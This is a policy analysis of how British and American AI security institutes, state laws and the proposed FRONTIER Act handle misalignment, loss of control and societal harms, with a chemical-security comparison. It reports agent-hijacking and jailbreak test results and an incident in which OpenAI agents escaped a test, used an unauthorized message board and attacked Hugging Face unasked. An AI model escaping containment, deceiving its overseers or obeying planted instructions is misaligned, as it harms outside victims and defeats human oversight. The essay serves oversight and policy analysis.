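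### Loss of control under the security label

Britain's AI Security Institute did much of the work its new name implies. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release.

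The institute also studied subjects that a security service might have left to others. Its researchers ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. Persuasion is as much an issue for people who use ordinary AI products as it is for countering foreign propaganda.

The best evidence on misalignment comes from the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in late November. It concerns the danger that people will lose control of AI, which could happen without a hostile actor. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors said they were highly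 uncertain about this. They were firmer about the remedies, writing that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months.

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries. The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Another is that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

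A body with "security" in its name warned its government about loss of control, and the government made the warning public. Critics of security framing would expect the opposite on both counts. But the letter shows what the directors consider important, and it is much weaker evidence of how many of their researchers work on the problem. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute in the October 2026 budget. That sum is for the institute as a whole, and the government justified its wider package by "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", so the figure doesn't show how much will be spent on alignment research.

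The institute's remit includes misalignment, but this does not oblige any developer to address it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary.

### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models are its most visible work under the new name. In 2025 it examined three DeepSeek models as part of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

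Two of those four measures, cost and adoption, concern trade rivalry rather than danger. CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at comparable performance, and that use of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Both findings fall under Lutnick's instruction to assess "the state of international AI competition".

The security tests were more informative. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents running one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running the American models, and that in simulations the DeepSeek agents sent phishing messages, ran malware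 and stole data. When CAISI tried to jailbreak the models, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A business choosing a model could use these results whatever it thought of China, and CAISI could run the same tests on any model.

CAISI also measured political content. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Political slant is close to the "bias" and "freedom of speech" that Britain had told its institute to leave alone. The American security evaluation included it because a foreign government backed it.

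In the summer of 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI estimated that its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The four-month gap in hacking ability agrees well with the British finding of four to seven months.

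CAISI plotted the models' overall ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a task would have about a 91 percent chance if it scored 400 points higher. The assessment found GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed, though NIST (2026) noted that they might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than those of other Chinese open-weight models.

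NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, weeks after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The other known exception to the halt, the July assessment of Kimi K3, also concerned a Chinese model. This supports part of the critics' complaint, because during the halt the American public could still learn about weaknesses in a rival's models but learned about American models mainly where they served as the comparison.

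### An incident without an adversary

The voluntary guidance that CAISI published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026 fits the critics' account much less well. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action.

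The definition excludes the cases that a counterintelligence officer would look for first. If an attacker hijacks an agent, or someone deliberately builds a backdoor into a model, the agencies treat the resulting behavior as instructed and do not count it as the main cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent's unauthorized financial transaction could be a control incident even if the agent hacked nothing.

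The NSA put its name to a public document about models that go wrong by themselves. Like the Senate bill on insider threats, this is evidence that security officials also look for dangers other than foreign enemies. However, companies can ignore the document, and it appeared three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the danger was already demonstrable even in Lutnick's sense.

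The attack can't be the whole explanation, because NIST had already brought more than 400 people together on May 14 to discuss managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". NIST published that report only in November, so the events of the summer may have influenced its emphasis. Even so, NIST, which is CAISI's parent agency, was working on incidents of this general kind before the attack, under a mission statement that didn't mention them.

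### Money and leadership

ABC News reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. The £120 million that Britain added in October is about 16 times CAISI's yearly allocation, though the government may spread it over several years. Some of what CAISI omits may therefore reflect its small budget.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns left as director in April 2026 and Chris Fall in July, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). Nobody gave a reason for Fall's resignation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

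The White House had meanwhile become more involved in CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that around April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the April date is right, White House officials were already helping to run CAISI when its public reports stopped in June, so the change in management, as well as the new executive order, may have contributed to the halt.

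Closeness to the head of government does not have to lead to secrecy. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists the British institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although the institute's own site still lists it under the science department. Burnham used that closeness to get an alarming letter published.

### Why one omission does not explain the other

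In the British case, Kyle excluded bias under the heading of security but still named models themselves as a possible source of danger. Whatever led him to exclude bias did not remove misalignment, though critics of national-security framing usually mention misalignment and societal harms together, as if the same cause removed both.

The security framing seems to have affected which societal harms the institutes' work included. Britain added fraud and child sexual abuse, which have criminals behind them. The United States measured political slant in models made under a foreign government. Neither founding statement assigns anyone to check whether an ordinary commercial model treats job applicants unfairly without anyone intending it. A societal harm was apparently much easier to include if officials could point to a culprit. Misalignment has no culprit either, but it could be included because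 its consequences might be so bad, once a minister took the forecasts seriously. Kyle did so in February 2025, relying on a scientific report. The American agencies published their definition of a control incident 20 months later, after an actual attack.

Two cases can't establish that the institutes' names explain the contrast between them. The governments differ in their attitude to regulation, their budgets and the number of frontier developers they want to please, and any of these could account for it. The public record is also lopsided. CAISI tests American models under agreements that don't require publication, and it may have looked for misalignment without disclosing that it had. The British case does show that a security label doesn't by itself exclude misalignment from an institute's work.

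In both countries a minister changed the institute's name and announced its new priorities, and a successor could do the same. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish CAISI in law, which would at least make the institute harder to abolish.

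## Rules written as public-safety law: state statutes and the FRONTIER Act

Gaps in security rules are evidence against the security framing only if rules written without that framing have fewer gaps. Three states have passed public-safety laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and Illinois's SB 315, under which independent audits begin in 2028. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) have proposed a federal public-safety law, the FRONTIER Act. States have no foreign intelligence services or export controls, so their legislators had little choice of framing. Congress can choose either framing, so the FRONTIER Act is a closer comparison with the defense acts, although it is not yet law.

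### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk." The law's reach depends mostly on how legislators defined that phrase.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three routes to that harm: giving someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack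 or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; and "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the same routes and an exclusion for certain information that models output.

Only the weapons route requires a person with bad intentions. The law covers a model that escapes its developer's control even if nobody intended it to, so California's largest developers already have a legal duty to address one form of misalignment. The duty is limited to disasters, however. Lying to overseers about small matters is also misalignment, but a company's framework need not address it unless it points to a possible catastrophe.

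California's reporting rules are narrower than its definition of risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer must report the theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists one more kind of incident, in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model deceived the developer outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

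If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys a company's records, the loss-of-control clause doesn't apply unless someone is physically hurt. Yet the developer may have to report a model that deceives the people monitoring it, even if it does no damage. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company could describe good tests for loss of control but run poor ones, and outsiders might not find out for a long time.

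### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A regulator that hears about an escaped model after three days may still be able to respond, which is less likely after 15 days.

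Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement partly answers the objection to California's law, but not until 2028.

### From a broad draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. They released a discussion draft for comment on June 4, 2026, two days after President Trump signed the executive order on classified model review (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The draft ran to 269 pages, with four titles covering frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The House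 Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

The draft gave some attention to societal harms. The table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists employment forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI, disclosures when employers announce mass layoffs, and a study of help for displaced workers. It also lists sections on financial crime and on using AI to impersonate federal officials. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports higher maximum fines for some kinds of fraud and calls the draft "a grab bag, not an omnibus". Most of these sections would have collected information about harm or punished people who misuse AI, rather than requiring developers to build models differently.

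On July 23 the same two members, with two more from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of the draft, and a comparison of the two documents confirms this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses the draft's sections on transparency and independent verification, often sentence for sentence, but drops those on the workforce, fraud and whistleblower protection. The draft would have established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its present funding. The FRONTIER Act, though written as a public-safety bill, instead gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

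This history matters for the argument about framing because the Great American AI Act lost its provisions on work and fraud without being part of a defense bill. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, gave a plainer reason for settling for less in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), where he called the bill "not perfect" but said he wanted one that "can actually pass this Congress".

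The sponsors also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The draft covered model conduct that might cause more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, counts such damage only if it might result from a single incident. Suppose a model running without supervision tricked 11 million people out of $100 each. The $1.1 billion total would meet the draft's threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act someone would first have to argue successfully that the 11 million thefts were one incident.

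On misalignment, by contrast, the federal texts are mostly stronger than California's law.

| Event | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable | Reportable |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable if it shows increased catastrophic risk | Not listed separately | Reportable if it shows increased catastrophic risk |
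| Failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | Not listed separately | Reportable | Not listed separately |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The deception clause in the FRONTIER Act covers a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This is close to what Apollo Research calls scheming, and the 2026 defense act mentions nothing like it. "Loss of control" is broader but vaguer, since neither federal text defines it. A company could read it as covering only a model that nobody can switch off, or also one that briefly left its test environment. The definition of a "control incident" that CAISI and the NSA published in October would settle many such cases if the Under Secretary adopted it.

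### Who would check the developers

The FRONTIER Act would put heavier duties on bigger companies. Every company that has trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model it releases and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, disclose its owners to the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would also need a government-licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months.

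The auditor would check whether the company kept its own promises, while the verification organization would judge whether those promises were good enough. The organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. An outside examiner would have to sign an opinion on whether the risk of losing control of a model was acceptable. Neither the defense acts nor the June order imposes similar requirements on any developer.

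The FRONTIER Act's standard for what counts as acceptable is weak. It requires mitigation adequate to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 billion accident, the expected loss is $20 million, and a model with a hundred million users could easily bring them benefits worth more than that. The company might then meet the standard without doing anything further, although the people living near the accident would surely want it to do more. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments that address this problem, but the definition doesn't require them.

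Coverage could also shrink over time. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the bill will not treat it as a frontier model. The NSA's secret benchmark handles this case better because it measures what a model can do. But a developer can check for itself whether it has crossed the bill's thresholds, since they are set in operations and dollars.

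### What the public would not see

Public-safety laws can also withhold information from the public. GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a summary of the California law, notes that the law exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to the Freedom of Information Act. Californians therefore cannot use a records request to get a company's report on a model that escaped, though they can read the company's framework.

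The federal bill follows the same pattern in more detail.

| Document under the FRONTIER Act | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The text, with redactions | An unredacted copy |
| Report on a new model, with results of risk assessments | The text, with redactions, at or before release | An unredacted copy |
| Independent verification report | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The full report |
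| Summary of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Nothing | The summary |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Nothing | The report, for the Under Secretary and states that opt in |
| Final emergency order | The order, with redactions | A copy for Congress within three days |

This is much more than the White House has published about its model review. Readers would learn which catastrophic risks a company tested for and what it found, which is the kind of information the Cato Institute asked for in August. They could also see if the tests did not cover loss of control.

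The companies would do the redacting, though, and could black out trade secrets, cybersecurity details, how their safeguards work, and anything that might endanger public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could challenge redactions in verification reports as too broad. The bill also exempts verification reports and their supporting materials from freedom-of-information requests. A developer that supplies a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons may delay its public report until it releases the model more widely, provided the Under Secretary has a copy. National security is therefore one of several grounds for secrecy here too, and information can be withheld without being classified.

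The bill's strictest limits on access apply to incident reports, which only officials who need to know could see. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information. After an escape from a testing environment, the company would have to tell the Under Secretary within three days, but would have no duty to tell anyone else unless lives were in danger. The bill would therefore mostly allow companies to keep such an escape private, although Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of its sponsors, said that it "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

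The broader draft would have kept the information CAISI received even more confidential. Companies' information would have been exempt from freedom-of-information law, CAISI could have published it only with the company's consent, and no government could have used it to regulate that company. Lawmakers usually offer such terms to persuade companies to share information voluntarily. The terms have little to do with espionage, and similar ones could appear in a law on aircraft or medicines.

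### An emergency power with reasons attached

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would have changed the June dispute over Anthropic's models. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one still under development. Because evading control is one of the routes to catastrophe, the Secretary could act against a model that its developer could not control without having to cite Russian military intelligence.

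A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and normally lapses after 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that the evidence supports it. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. It must explain the risk and state the conditions for lifting the restriction, and the Secretary must publish it, with redactions where necessary. Lutnick's June 12 letter did not give Anthropic a specific explanation or a hearing.

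The sponsors also tried to stop officials from bypassing this procedure. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit depends on the reason the official gives. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would acquire the models, and a future secretary could cite the same risk and argue that section 8 didn't apply. A court might look past the stated reason, since the bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also allows orders that apply to particular categories of people, so a secretary could still treat users differently based on nationality.

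These provisions show that Congress can write an emergency power that takes effect within hours and still requires the government to explain itself a few weeks later, which weakens the excuse that acting quickly requires secrecy. The comparison with export law therefore supports the critics on secrecy. It supports them less on content, because section 8, like export law, would not cover a model that discriminates against job applicants or encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

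### A safety bill with classified tests

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* does not fit easily on either side of the comparison. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would offer classified testing. On its face, this is a stronger form of the security approach than the June order, whose framework is voluntary.

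Yet the bill treats loss of control more fully than any of the public-safety laws. It describes a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system, for example, acts against its instructions, changes its own safety constraints without permission, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down. It separately defines scheming as a system deceiving its operators about its abilities or aims. The harmful events that the program would study also include the erosion of civil liberties and damage to labor markets, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave out.

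Hawley and Blumenthal's bill combines classified tests with a broad range of hazards. It is only a proposal, and a Department of Energy laboratory might in practice focus on weapons and leave the labor market to others. But its text shows that rules can keep testing secret without covering only a few hazards. A critic who wants rules to cover more hazards could support the bill while objecting to its limits on who sees the results.

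### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face without any person telling them to. It is unclear whether California's law would require a report of such an event. Its clauses on loss of control and theft of weights would not apply, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents' unauthorized message board might count under its deception clause as deceiving the developer to get around its controls, but someone would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act is much simpler to apply here, because it makes a loss of control reportable whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the loss of control from the point when it had good reason to believe that one had occurred.

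On prevention, the FRONTIER Act requires developers to protect model weights against unauthorized transfer, but not to keep a model inside its test environment. The June draft came closer, because its list of what a safety framework must cover included managing catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of a model, "including such risk from such model circumventing an oversight mechanism". SB 53 has a similar item. The sponsors left this item out of the FRONTIER Act's list in a text dated July 22, one day before they introduced the bill and in the same week that Houchin was warning about an escape. Internal use still comes up in the summaries for the Under Secretary and in the work of the verification organizations. But smaller developers do not need a verification organization, and their published frameworks could have left out this risk.

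Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, noticed the gap, and by late August he was pushing to add language on containing models and to hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, both on July 23. The House was not moving quickly on AI in general, and none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by September 17 had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

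### The December hearing

Other intrusions by AI agents followed, and the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on them on December 2. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that after midterm elections in which hostility to AI had been prominent, Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies "cannot claim that their models are simply too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own systems.

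Morgan Plummer, a witness from Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for mandatory tests of dangerous cyber capabilities before release, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. In November, three House members had outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks and to disclose how they use AI to do research without human direction.

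Republicans on the committee and industry groups preferred to start with existing laws. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and doubted that a rule that takes two or three years to write would fit the technology when it took effect. But the hacking law is a poor match for these cases because, as Johnson points out, it requires specific intent to gain unauthorized access, and in many of the reported incidents no person asked the agent to break into anything. Hawley had suggested earlier in the year that Congress amend the law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacking.

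Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors technological progress, disputed the idea that the models had gone "rogue". He argued that people had designed the test environments, given the agents their credentials, set their objectives and supervised the runs, and that the law could require those people to take reasonable care. METR and others have also said that companies deliberately lowered their safeguards during testing. Chilson's argument is a good one about liability, but misalignment still matters. A company can be at fault for a careless test and still need to know what its models are likely to do. If models reliably stayed within the spirit of their instructions, a badly built test environment would be much less dangerous.

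### Did misalignment need a cyberattack to get noticed?

The breach cannot explain why these laws mention loss of control, because legislators working on public safety wrote misalignment into their texts when it was still largely a forecast. California's statute included the phrase "evading the control" in September 2025, ten months before the breach, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill the same month. The Great American AI Act draft listed loss of control as a reportable incident in June 2026. Even the FRONTIER Act's clause on deception probably came from California's law, since it repeats that law's conditions almost exactly.

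After July, politicians talked about misalignment more urgently and in different terms. At the December hearing, members of Congress talked about breaches, security gaps and hacking law. Plummer's list began with tests for whether a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, not whether it would use them unasked. Containment language is meant to keep a badly behaved model from escaping, which is worthwhile but doesn't address why the model tried to escape. The cyberattack seems to have brought misalignment to the attention of people who had ignored it, but mainly as a computer security problem.

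A model that misled its developer for months without touching anyone else's servers would have worried researchers at least as much. But it would have had no outside victim, and committees would have had less to ask about under existing law. It is hard to say, but I doubt it would have led to a hearing so soon.

### Why ordinary harms are still missing

The public-safety texts differ from the security rules as the critics predict. SB 53 requires the largest developers to address loss of control, and the FRONTIER Act would add outside examiners. Under the public-safety texts, the public can also read companies' frameworks and risk assessments. The defense acts permit the Pentagon to test for misalignment but don't require it to, and section 3 of the June order doesn't mention misalignment.

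But the public-safety texts also omit societal harms, and no defense committee or intelligence agency can be blamed for that. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that SB 53 deals with catastrophe "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The FRONTIER Act has the same limits. Theft by false pretenses can count as a catastrophe only if the model acts without meaningful supervision and the losses exceed $1 billion in one incident. Discrimination, surveillance and job loss don't count at any scale.

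Part of the explanation is that the FRONTIER Act divides responsibility between federal and state law. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have done. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's limits on state law would have lasted only three years, while the FRONTIER Act gives no end date. Section 9 would still let states protect children from AI and use civil-rights, consumer and privacy law against those who deploy it. The sponsors apparently thought such laws should handle ordinary harms. This leaves a gap when a harm results from how a developer trained its model and the state can act only against the company that deployed it.

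Sponsors of a security rule could offer the same defense. The June order does not repeal any civil-rights law, and an official could reasonably say that the NSA is the wrong agency to check hiring software for bias. If this division of labor is a fair defense of the FRONTIER Act, it is also a fair defense of the order, provided another law actually covers the harm.

A critic could object, with some justification, that this comparison is flawed because the public-safety laws draw on security thinking. Their list of catastrophes begins with weapons, their thresholds concern mass death, and the FRONTIER Act lets companies redact for national security. Securitization theory is about existential threats, and a law limited to catastrophes has the same focus even if no military official helped write it. But the critic would then be objecting to the focus on catastrophe rather than to national-security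 framing. If that focus is what excludes bias and lost jobs, moving a rule from a defense bill to a public-safety bill will not bring them back, although it may well add misalignment.

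## Two older security-first regimes: chemical plants and atomic energy

Someone can support a security rule while admitting that it leaves out misalignment or everyday harms, because they expect Congress to widen it later. The AI rules are too new to show whether Congress will do so, but two older American regimes also began as security measures. Congress created security rules for chemical plants in 2006, never widened them much, and let them lapse in 2023. Atomic energy law began in 1946 with secrecy and a government monopoly, and within three decades it provided for an independent regulator with a duty to protect the public.

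### Chemical security in a spending act

Hazardous chemicals can kill a plant's neighbors whether a terrorist releases them or a valve fails. Federal law already covered accidents through an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prevention program and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protections for workers. But until 2006 the government had no power over security at most plants, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), the notice that introduced the security rules.

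After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey proposed a bill built around "inherently safer technology", which means removing a hazard instead of guarding it. A plant can store less of a dangerous chemical, dilute it or switch to a milder one. A plant that replaces chlorine gas with liquid bleach no longer has a tank of gas that a terrorist could blow up or a careless worker could puncture. *The Broad Reach of Chemical Security Regulations*, by the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, explains that Corzine wanted plants to cut their stocks until they were no longer attractive targets. Chemical companies fought the bill because they feared it would make some processes unprofitable and let federal officials second-guess their engineers. Congress passed nothing until 2006, when negotiators agreed on a deal that moved away from safer technology.

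Corzine also presented his bill as a security measure, defending safer chemistry as protection against terrorism. The broad version failed because of industry opposition, which counts against the idea that the security framing narrowed the rules.

The deal became section 550 of the Homeland Security Appropriations Act for 2007, which President George W. Bush signed on October 4, 2006. Like a defense bill, a spending act is must-pass, because a department cannot operate for long without money. Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write the rules and set its authority to expire after three years.

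Under the resulting Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a plant that held more than a set amount of any of 322 listed chemicals had to report this in an online survey. The department used the answers to identify high-risk plants and sort them into four tiers. A high-risk plant then had to assess its vulnerability to certain kinds of attack and write a security plan that met 18 standards, on matters such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks. Inspectors visited every two years. About 42,000 facilities had completed the survey by December 2019, and the department rated 3,310 of them high-risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020). The department could fine a plant up to $25,000 a day for violating an order and eventually close it. No federal rule yet puts duties this strong on private AI developers in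 general.

### The bar on requiring a particular measure

Section 550 allowed the department to reject a plan that fell short of the standards, but not "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure". The clause let plants choose their own methods, so one might protect its boundary with a wall and another with cameras and guards. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* reports that the department took the clause to mean it could not require plants to adopt safer technology, or even to consider it.

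Unions, advocacy groups and some members of Congress had asked the department to make plants at least analyze safer options. Their opponents answered that safer technology was an environmental idea with no place in a security rule. Here the security framing did help keep the rule narrow, because it gave opponents a reason to call the wider duty off-topic. Their better arguments were that a mandate might move the risk elsewhere, for example if a plant that stored less needed more truck deliveries, and that officials would struggle to write one requirement that suited thousands of different processes.

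The rules nevertheless encouraged safer chemistry indirectly. A plant that cut its stocks enough could drop to a lower tier or leave the program, and the Congressional Research Service found that hundreds of facilities had made changes that did one or the other. The changes made their neighbors safer from accidents as well as from terrorists, and Congress did not have to amend the statute.

In 2010 the Obama administration proposed that every high-risk chemical plant should assess safer methods. It also proposed that regulators should be able to require plants in the two highest risk tiers to adopt those methods if they were feasible and improved security. Congress rewrote the statute in 2014 but kept the ban on requiring them.

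### The water exemption

Section 550 exempted water systems and wastewater treatment works, many of which keep large amounts of chlorine. The Department of Homeland Security and the EPA had been asking Congress to close this gap since 2008. In 2019 the department estimated that the exemption covered more than 9,700 high-risk facilities, nearly three times as many as it regulated.

The House Homeland Security Committee defended the exemption in 2014, noting that a 2002 law already required drinking-water systems to assess their vulnerabilities. It also thought that adding almost 70,000 water and wastewater facilities would overwhelm a program that was only beginning to work properly. Water utilities argued that closing a utility for breaking a security rule would leave a town without water for drinking or firefighting. These are serious objections to shutting down a waterworks, but they don't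 explain why the department could not inspect one.

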